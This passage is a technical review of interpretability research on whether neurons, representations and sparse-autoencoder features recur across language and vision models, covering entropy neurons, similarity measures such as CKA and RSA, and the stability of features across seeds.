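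Almost all universal neurons in the later layers fit one of these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues also measured the effects of every neuron, universal or not, in all five GPT2-medium models. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the end. The same order appeared in every seed. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, which might have caused this pattern, so they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same results.

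The mixture of roles at each depth recurs from model to model, even though only about 1% of GPT2-medium's individual neurons pass the cut-off, so this regularity is broader than the one the score measures. But the evidence comes entirely from patterns in the weights, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't intervene on these neurons. The direct calculation also leaves out the final normalisation and anything later layers do with a neuron's output, so it should be most accurate near the end of the network, where fewer layers remain to change the result.

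Gurnee et al. also suggest why a model would have both neurons that raise the probability of a year and neurons that lower it. The suppression neurons may respond whenever a year is plausible but uncertain, which would explain why they activate more often before actual years. Combining several neurons with partly independent errors could then produce a better estimate than any one of them. Gurnee et al. did not test this hypothesis by disabling the neurons either.

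### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found another role by looking for neurons with unusually large weights. One neuron in the final layer of GPT2-medium-a had the 15th largest weights in the model and the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron. This was puzzling because a neuron in the final layer can affect only the prediction, and weight decay should have shrunk its weights if they did nothing.

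They proposed that the neuron acts through the normalisation step. Leaving out constants that they fold into neighbouring weights, the model computes its logits as

$$\text{logits}=\mathbf{W}_U\,\frac{\mathbf{x}-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x})+\epsilon}}$$

where **x** is the final residual stream, *x̄* is the mean of its entries, **W**ᵤ is the unembedding matrix and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron can add a large vector to **x** in directions that **W**ᵤ almost ignores. This increases the variance, and hence the divisor, so all the logits shrink together. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving them to 2, 1 and 0 gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is the same, but the distribution is flatter, which means that its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is higher.

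Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at different values and doing the same for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the divisor and the entropy, while the rank of the correct token stayed mostly unchanged. A neuron in the previous layer, whose output points in almost the opposite direction, had the opposite effect. GPT2-small-a contained an even more pronounced pair. But fixing an activation doesn't show how the model uses the neuron on ordinary text. In some cases, a higher activation also reduced the entropy. The random neurons excluded the 10% of neurons with the largest weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of large weights from that of their direction.

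Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism more directly. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in prediction error over 25,600 tokens. They repeated this with the normalisation's divisor fixed at its original value, which blocks any effect that passes through it. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, the two measurements didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained with the divisor fixed.

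Stolfo and colleagues also identified the directions that entropy neurons write to. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of them to almost zero. The entropy neurons' outputs lie almost entirely in those dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues checked for this property and for effects that pass through the normalisation, and found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The effects vary between models, but this is good evidence that the mechanism recurs across model families. It doesn't show that individual neurons in those models activate on the same inputs, because the researchers identified the neurons in each model separately instead of matching their activations.

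On ordinary text, entropy neurons seem to work as a hedge. In GPT-2 small, one of the strongest slightly increases the error when the model is right but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also tested this neuron on passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. GPT-2 becomes much more confident during the repetition because it can predict each token from the first copy. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy, the model became even more confident, and the entropy during the repetition fell by as much as 70%.

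The same study found token frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. Pythia 410M's predictions are closer to these frequencies when they are less certain. One neuron that moves predictions towards these frequencies does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

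### Switching attention heads off

An attention head assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, then adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. The weights sum to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight. Many heads place nearly all their weight on the marker at the start of the sequence. In GPT2-medium-a, the marker's contribution to the output of the median head is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. If 95% of the weight falls on the marker, the other tokens contribute only a twentieth of what they would if they shared all the weight, so the head's output is very small.

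Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that control this switch. A head calculates its weights by comparing a vector for the current token, the query, with a vector for each available token, the key. They scored every pair of neuron and head by

$$h=\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,\mathbf{W}_Q^{\top}\,\mathbf{k}_{\text{first}}$$

where **w**ₒᵤₜ is the neuron's output direction, **W**_Q is the matrix that produces the head's query, and **k** with the subscript "first" is the key of the opening marker. A positive score suggests that the neuron directs the head's attention towards the marker and so turns the head down. A negative score suggests the opposite.

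Gurnee et al. then intervened on the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5. At each sampled token, they removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input and changed nothing else. Where the neuron had been active, the head gave less weight to the marker and produced a larger output, as predicted. They show five more examples from later layers of the same model. The interventions support the mechanism, but they all used GPT2-medium-a, so they don't show that sibling models have corresponding neurons.

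Stolfo and colleagues used the same switch when they forced certain heads that respond to repeated text to attend only to the first token. This substantially reduced the activation of the entropy neuron from their repetition experiment, which makes the model less confident. The result links the two mechanisms, because switching off the heads weakened the neuron's signal.

### Universal neurons during training

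Nandan and colleagues examined when universal neurons appear. They scored the five GPT2-small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, the last being three quarters of the way through training. The shares below are averages over comparisons with the other four models.

| Training steps | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
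| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the growth occurs between the first two checkpoints, although Nandan and colleagues describe it as steady. At the 0.5 cut-off, the share rises by 0.82 percentage points and then by only 0.15. At the first checkpoint, it is already 83% of its value at the last checkpoint. Most universal neurons must therefore form in the first quarter of training, and finding out when would require earlier checkpoints.

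These shares also depend on how "universal" is defined. The July 2025 version of the study applies the cut-off to a neuron's score against each sibling separately, while another version applies it to the average over the four, as Gurnee and colleagues did. Using separate scores probably increases the share slightly, because more neurons score between 0.4 and 0.5 than between 0.5 and 0.6, so random variation will lift more neurons over the cut-off than it drops below it. This is another reason not to compare 5.71% directly with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found.

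More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. The figure exceeded 90% in the last two layers and was lower in the early-middle ones. If status at one checkpoint had no bearing on status at the next, only about 6% would remain universal. Some of the losses may be trivial, since a neuron's score can fall from 0.51 to 0.49 with hardly any change in what the neuron does. However, a neuron could change from one shared feature to another and count as universal both times. Correlating each neuron with its own later self would show whether this happened.

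### Removing the universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues also tested how much universal neurons matter by setting their activations to zero. This substantially changed the model's predictions and increased its error. They report that doing the same to "all non-universal neurons" changed very little.

That second result is hard to believe if "all" has its usual meaning. At a share of 5.71%, GPT2-small has about 2,100 universal neurons and 34,800 others. Setting the others to zero would remove most of the network's MLP computation, so it would be very surprising if the predictions barely changed. Elsewhere, Nandan and colleagues call the comparison set "control (non-universal) neurons", which may mean a smaller sample, but they don't give its size. If the control also contained about 2,100 neurons, the experiment would show that universal neurons matter more than an equal number of others,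 but it would show very little if the control was much smaller.

Setting neurons to zero also affects universal and non-universal neurons differently. A universal neuron's activation is usually close to zero, so zeroing it mostly removes its rare, strong activations. A typical non-universal neuron is active more often and has an average activation further from zero, which later layers depend on. Zeroing it removes that average as well as the information the neuron carries. This bias should make non-universal neurons look more important, but Nandan and colleagues found the opposite. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average, as Stolfo and colleagues did, would avoid the bias.

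The test could also exaggerate the importance of universal neurons in other ways. These neurons have larger weights, so removing an active one tends to change the residual stream more. Some may also help produce the distinctive signal at the beginning-of-sequence token that many attention heads use to switch off, so removing them could disrupt heads throughout the network. A fair control would therefore remove the same number of non-universal neurons with similarly large weights from the same layers.

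Nandan and colleagues did by far the most damage when they removed universal neurons from the first layer. This fits the finding that unigram neurons are concentrated in the first two layers, where they may extend the token embeddings that every later layer relies on. But a large effect from removing a whole set doesn't mean each neuron in it matters. Qin and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, found that disabling part of a small set of critical neurons had little effect, while disabling the complete set caused a sudden collapse in performance. Removing universal neurons in gradually larger groups would show whether the damage in GPT-2 builds up evenly or depends on a few of them.

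## Comparing whole feature spaces between models

Only a few percent of the neurons in GPT-2 have close counterparts in versions of the model trained from different random seeds. These models may still hold much the same information, in directions that each model spreads over its neurons differently. Detecting this shared information requires comparing whole activation spaces in a way that does not depend on their axes.

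The most direct way to compare two feature spaces is to rotate one until it fits the other. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, did this with twelve language models from four families. For each model, they calculated the rotation or reflection that brought its activations closest to an average over all the models, then tested these rotations on 300 held-out inputs. They took one model's activations for an input and searched for the nearest activations in another model. These belonged to the same input in 55% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.33% by chance. The fitting procedure can't have created this agreement by itself, because rotations leave all distances within a model unchanged and the test used new inputs. The match is still loose, since individual coordinates of the aligned models correlated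 at only about 0.5 on average, and retrieval only requires the right input to be closer than the other 299.

### Measures that ignore rotation

Most studies don't look for the rotation itself. They use measures that give the same result however either space is turned.

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, researchers calculate the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, then correlate the two lists, often by rank. Suppose model A places "cat" at (0, 0), "dog" at (5, 0) and "car" at (0, 10), while model B places them at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (−8, 6). B is a rotated copy of A, so the coordinates of "dog" and "car" differ but the distances are the same.

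| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| cat–car | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| dog–car | 11.2 | 11.2 | 9 |

The RSA score of A and B is 1. In C, "cat" is closer to "car" than to "dog". This swaps the two shortest distances, so the rank correlation between A and C is 0.5.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the shortest distances. For each input *i*, let *N*ᴬ(*i*) be the set of its *k* nearest neighbours in model A and *N*ᴮ(*i*) the same set in model B. The overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common over all *n* inputs:

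$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|N^A(i)\cap N^B(i)\right|}{k}$$

With *k* = 1, models A and C have an overlap of two thirds. In both models, "cat" is the nearest neighbour of "dog" and of "car", but the nearest neighbour of "cat" differs.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Kornblith and colleagues recommended, compares tables of similarities instead of distances. Let *K*ᴬᵢⱼ be the inner product of model A's activations for inputs *i* and *j*, after subtracting the model's average activation. Then

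$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(K^A_{ij}\right)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(K^B_{ij}\right)^2}}$$

This works much like a correlation between the two tables. It is 1 when the tables are proportional.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is the most permissive of the four. It first reduces each space to the directions in which the activations vary most. It then finds a weighted sum of A's directions and a weighted sum of B's that correlate as strongly as possible, then further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations.

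| Measure | What it compares | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | Best-correlated combinations of the main directions | Any invertible linear transformation of those directions |
| RSA by rank | The order of all distances | Rotation, and any stretching that keeps the order |
| CKA | All pairwise similarities | Rotation and uniform scaling |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Who is near whom | Anything that keeps each input's nearest neighbours |

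Two models can score high on one measure of similarity and low on another, and much of the recent debate about universality is over which measure to trust.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and captions correspond to the shadows, and capable models trained on either should come to represent the same underlying world. The hypothesis predicts that models grow more alike as they improve.

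Huh and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence. They grouped vision models by their performance on a range of visual tasks and found that strong models resembled one another more closely than weak ones did. They also ran 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia through vision models and the captions through language models trained only on text, then measured nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. For example, a BLOOM model with 0.56 billion parameters ranked lowest on both language performance and alignment with the vision model DINOv2, while LLaMA 65B ranked highest on both.

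*Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) summarises three explanations that Huh and colleagues give for the trend. Fewer representations work for many tasks at once than for a few, so general models have less room to differ. Larger models are more likely than smaller ones to reach a shared solution. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens as they grow.

The absolute level of agreement is low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Back into Plato's Cave* with DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, and found an overlap of 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but the hypothesis also depends on the overlap continuing to rise and on it reflecting a shared model of reality.

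### How model size affects the measures

A larger model can get a higher similarity score without being more similar to the model it is compared with. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, attribute this to the width and number of its layers.

Width matters because CKA isn't zero for unrelated representations. Suppose someone shuffles the captions so that each picture has a random one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA that remains:

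$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{n-1}$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and *r* is the effective dimension of each layer, roughly the number of directions over which its activations spread. With 1,024 inputs, the CKA expected by chance is 0.05 if both models have an effective dimension of 50, and 0.29 if both have an effective dimension of 300. Wider models tend to have a higher effective dimension, so their CKA can rise even when the pictures and captions are unrelated. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), which doesn't depend on the model.

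Depth affects the score because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest result. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. The highest score expected by chance rises with the number of comparisons, as it did in the GPT-2 experiments when searching for each neuron's best match.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model many times and repeat the whole search each time, including the choice of the best layers. They take the score that only 5% of the results exceed as the threshold τ, and rescale the original score *s* so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

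$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Calibration turns a raw score of 0.40 into 0.20 when the threshold is 0.25. Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

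That conclusion is probably too strong for CKA. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but isn't zero, and Shi and colleagues found that the correction can remove a trend. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose the best match in a large model scores 0.40 at a layer where chance gives 0.10, but chance gives 0.30 at another layer. The correction then subtracts roughly 0.30. If the highest chance level grows faster with model size than the best match does, calibrated scores fall while raw scores rise.

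Shi and colleagues measured the effect in four families of language models, comparing each with 17 vision models. The trend below is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA score, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Raw trend | Calibrated trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
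| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right. They had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the direction of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

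Even nearest-neighbour overlap depends on apparently minor choices about how to prepare the activations. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, Shi and colleagues found a size trend of 0.84 for overlap and 0.70 for CKA when they used Huh and colleagues' method, which includes clipping extreme values. When they only scaled each list of activations to the same length, the trends became −0.92 and −1.00. A few unusually large activations may therefore determine whether larger models in a family look more or less like vision models.

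### How sample size affects the measures

Huh and colleagues searched for ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs, so each neighbourhood covered about 1% of the collection. In such a small collection, two models may share a neighbour because no other input is similarly close. A picture of a particular car, for example, will have few other cars nearby. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. The models would then disagree even though both matches are reasonable.

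Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the same 1,024 queries and enlarging the collection to 15 million. The overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1. These figures are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million at that size. But two identical spaces would overlap completely at any scale, so the fall shows that the pictures and captions share mostly coarse structure. When *k* was instead kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. The models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. The trend with language ability also weakened in a collection of one million and levelled off for recent models.

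A falling overlap would mean little if it fell for every pair of models. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap on collections of 256 to 16,384 images. Each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap between vision and language models by about a third. The reduction was about 14% for pairs of vision models and less than 1% for pairs of Pythia-410M models that differed only by seed. If the neighbours were random, each doubling would halve the overlap. So agreement doesn't necessarily collapse as the collection grows, and language models that differ only by seed share fine structure as well as coarse. This result is more encouraging for universality between language models than the comparisons with vision models are.

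Other replies dispute what kind of structure the models share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes relations, such as which inputs are connected, from exact distances, and finds that relations converge both locally and across the whole space. To test the whole space, it links all the inputs in each model into a tree by the shortest possible connections, then compares the trees of two models. But such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the tree comparison mostly repeats the local result.

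*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations, which multiply as models grow, rather than a shared reality. This is a serious problem for raw CKA, because its chance scores rise with model size, but less serious for nearest-neighbour overlap, which passes the shuffling test. Passing that test shows only that the models respond to something the pictures and their captions have in common, not that they represent reality.

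### Shared dimensions in vision models

A score for a whole space doesn't show which parts of it recur. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* therefore divides the spaces of 162 vision models into comparable parts. The researchers ran 22,248 photographs of objects through each model and used its second-to-last layer to build a table of similarities between the photographs. They then approximated each table with 50 dimensions. Each dimension is a list of non-negative numbers, one per photograph, showing how strongly the photograph belongs to it. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for food.

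These lists refer to the same photographs in every model, so the researchers could compare them directly. For each pair of models, they found the one-to-one matching of dimensions with the highest total similarity. The score of dimension *k* in model *m* is its average similarity to its partners in the other *M* − 1 models:

$$u(m,k)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\left(\mathbf{w}_{m,k},\,\mathbf{w}_{m',\pi(k)}\right)$$

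**w** is the list of numbers for a dimension, π(*k*) is the partner of dimension *k* in model *m*′, and cos² is the squared cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. The researchers then corrected the score for chance.

The 8,100 scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, with no sharp division between universal and other dimensions. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed at only about 0.84, so the highest score was 64% of the practical maximum. People who looked at each dimension's top photographs found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. The most universal dimensions mostly represented kinds of objects, sometimes combined with a visual property.

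These results fit the Platonic hypothesis's claim that models share content, but not its claim that they converge as they improve. A model's average score had almost no correlation with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or number of parameters (0.08). This doesn't directly refute the second claim, because the score compares each model with all the others, strong and weak, rather than comparing strong models only with one another. Still, if capable models were converging on a common set of dimensions, one would expect some sign of it among 162 models.

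Universal dimensions also weren't more important to the models than model-specific ones. Removing either kind from the approximation of a model's similarity table did about the same damage on average. In GPT-2, removing universal neurons seemed to do more damage than removing others, but that experiment measured the effect on predictions rather than similarities.

The chance correction in the vision study controls for something different from the rotated baseline in Gurnee et al. Non-negative lists usually overlap somewhat by chance. If two unrelated dimensions each have a value of 1 for a random half of the photographs and 0 for the rest, their squared cosine is about 0.25. If each covers only a tenth, it is about 0.01. Shuffling the photographs in one model measures this chance overlap, so that broad dimensions don't seem universal merely because they are broad. The rotated baseline mixes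 the neurons instead, so a signal that runs through hundreds of neurons in every model would easily pass a shuffling test but barely exceed the rotated baseline.

Untrained networks, random noise and raw pixels all scored near the bottom of the scale, so the photographs or the architectures alone probably did not produce the higher scores.

### The geometry of sparse-autoencoder features

All the comparisons so far start from inputs that correspond by design, such as a picture and its caption. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares the SAE features themselves, testing whether their directions are arranged similarly in two models. For example, features for months might lie close together in both.

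This requires knowing which feature in one model corresponds to which in the other. Lan and colleagues ran the same text through both models and paired each feature with the one whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then filtered the pairs in three ways:

- They removed pairs whose strongest activations fell on punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding.
- They kept only pairs that shared at least one keyword among their five most strongly activating tokens.
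- In their main results, they also removed pairs in which several features had the same partner.

Finally, they listed the directions of the remaining features in matching order and compared the two lists with SVCCA and RSA. They used the activation correlations only to pair features. The scores depend on the directions, so pairing by correlation doesn't guarantee a high score. In some cases, pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

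Lan and colleagues found one of the clearest similarities between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. SVCCA was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.009 when they paired the same features at random, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. They used only ten random pairings, but the gaps are so large that more would hardly change the result. Scores were generally highest between middle layers, and the first layer of each model showed no significant similarity to any other.

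The two scores suggest different degrees of similarity. An RSA of 0.195 means that the ranking of distances between features in one model explains only about 4% of the variation in the other model's ranking. That is much more than expected by chance, but most of the detailed arrangement differs.

Filtering limits the claim further. In most comparisons, Lan and colleagues kept between 10% and 30% of the pairs, typically about 20%, which leaves roughly 3,300 of the 16,384 features in a Gemma SAE. In a comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, they kept 7%, and SVCCA was 0.3. The random baseline shuffles pairs within the filtered set, so it confirms that the pairing matters there but doesn't test the features that the filter removed. The evidence supports a shared arrangement among features that are easy to match, not between entire feature spaces. Lan and colleagues largely accept this, writing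 of similar subspaces and calling the features "weakly universal".

Lan and colleagues also used little text, calculating correlations for the Gemma models from about 22,500 tokens, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million for GPT-2. A feature that activates on one token in 10,000 would appear about twice in the smaller sample. If two unrelated features each activate only once, on the same token, their correlation is 1, and with thousands of features some such coincidences are almost certain. The keyword filter can't reliably remove them, because both features may have that token as their keyword. Wrong pairs should mostly lower the similarity of the directions, so they probably didn't cause the high scores. But the results are much more informative about common features than rare ones. Lan and colleagues report that changing the text and the number of tokens made no drastic difference.

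They also compared groups of features related to one concept, which they found by searching for keywords among the most strongly activating tokens. The table shows SVCCA scores comparing layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. The random score is the average after shuffling the pairs within the group.

| Group | Pythia features | Score | Random | Gemma features | Score | Random |
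|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Every group passed the shuffling test except countries in Gemma, where 7% of random pairings scored at least as high (p = 0.07, against a cut-off of 0.05). That group has only 21 features, so the failure may be due to its size and doesn't show that the two models arrange countries differently. All the groups, including countries, scored higher than random sets of features of the same size.

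The random scores also suggest that SVCCA may be comparing very little of each space. Two unrelated lists of *n* numbers have an average correlation, ignoring its sign, of about 0.8/√*n*. This gives 0.05 for 228 features, 0.07 for 126 and 0.14 for 32, which match the random scores for those groups in Pythia. If SVCCA had averaged over five directions from each space, chance alone would have given about 0.4 for the 24 emotion features, but their random score was 0.15. The scores therefore seem to rest on one main direction per space, although Lan and colleagues define SVCCA as an average over several. If this also holds for the Gemma layers, a score of 0.70 means that the main way in which the matched features differ from one another is similar in the two models. That would help explain why the RSA score, which uses every pairwise distance, is so much lower.

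## Matching sparse-autoencoder features one by one

Sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features should match across models better than neurons do, because SAEs are trained to undo the superposition that gives neurons several meanings. But two SAEs trained on the same model may learn different features if they start from different random weights. A low match between two models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well two SAEs trained on the same model match.

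### Two autoencoders on one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this control on Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP layer, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed.

An SAE feature has two directions. Its encoder direction **w**ᵢ determines when it activates, and its decoder direction **d**ᵢ is what it adds to the reconstruction. In a standard SAE, the activation is

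$$f_i(\mathbf{x})=\max\left(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i\right)$$

where *b*ᵢ is a learned constant. Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest activations at each token and set the rest to zero.

The method compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. An algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average cosine, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines are at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees but is still far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

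By this rule, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features reappear reliably, while others hardly ever do.

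Features that don't reappear can still be meaningful. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description predicted its activations well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words. On average, though, features found by more of the SAEs were easier to interpret.

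Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds also depends on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rises with longer training. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation (an L1 penalty) agree more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared.

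The result also depends on the measure. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three: the average best cosine, the share of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. Autoencoders can score high on either of the first two and much lower on the third.

### Which features depend on the seed

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with that feature's own was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Many features reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The average is well above 42% partly because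 this rule ignores the encoder, but the model, layer and dictionary size also differ.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Unstable features activated less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features.

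Unstable features also contributed less to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of features to zero and fed the resulting reconstruction back into the model. Removing a group of stable features increased the prediction error much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The features that differ between SAEs therefore mostly have little individual effect.

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to SAEs describing the same region of activation space differently. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. An SAE could cover the circle's plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and any starting angle would work as well as another. If a second SAE starts 60 degrees further round, each of its directions has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart. None of the three features would match, although both SAEs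 cover the same plane.

The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is decent but not conclusive. The unstable directions have an effective dimension of about 59–65% of the whole space, compared with 80–81% for the stable ones. But a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length, so the unstable regions of two SAEs would overlap considerably by chance. The stronger evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another, which requires unstable features to lie in similar parts of the space in both.

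An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features stop changing with more training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. In one type of SAE, the share of features with a strict match in the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE.

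Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on growing samples converge to the same features under certain conditions. One is that the best dictionary is unique, apart from the order of its entries. The circle violates this condition because every starting angle is equally good, however much data there is. The SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia saw 16 times as much data as the largest run here but shared only 42% of their features, which also suggests that more data won't remove all the disagreement.

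All these studies match features by direction, but two features that point the same way may activate on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this with two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution at one layer, recorded the change in the network's output, and then did the same with the matching feature from another SAE. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions.

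The same comparison is simpler at the layer where the features are removed:

$$\text{error}=1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

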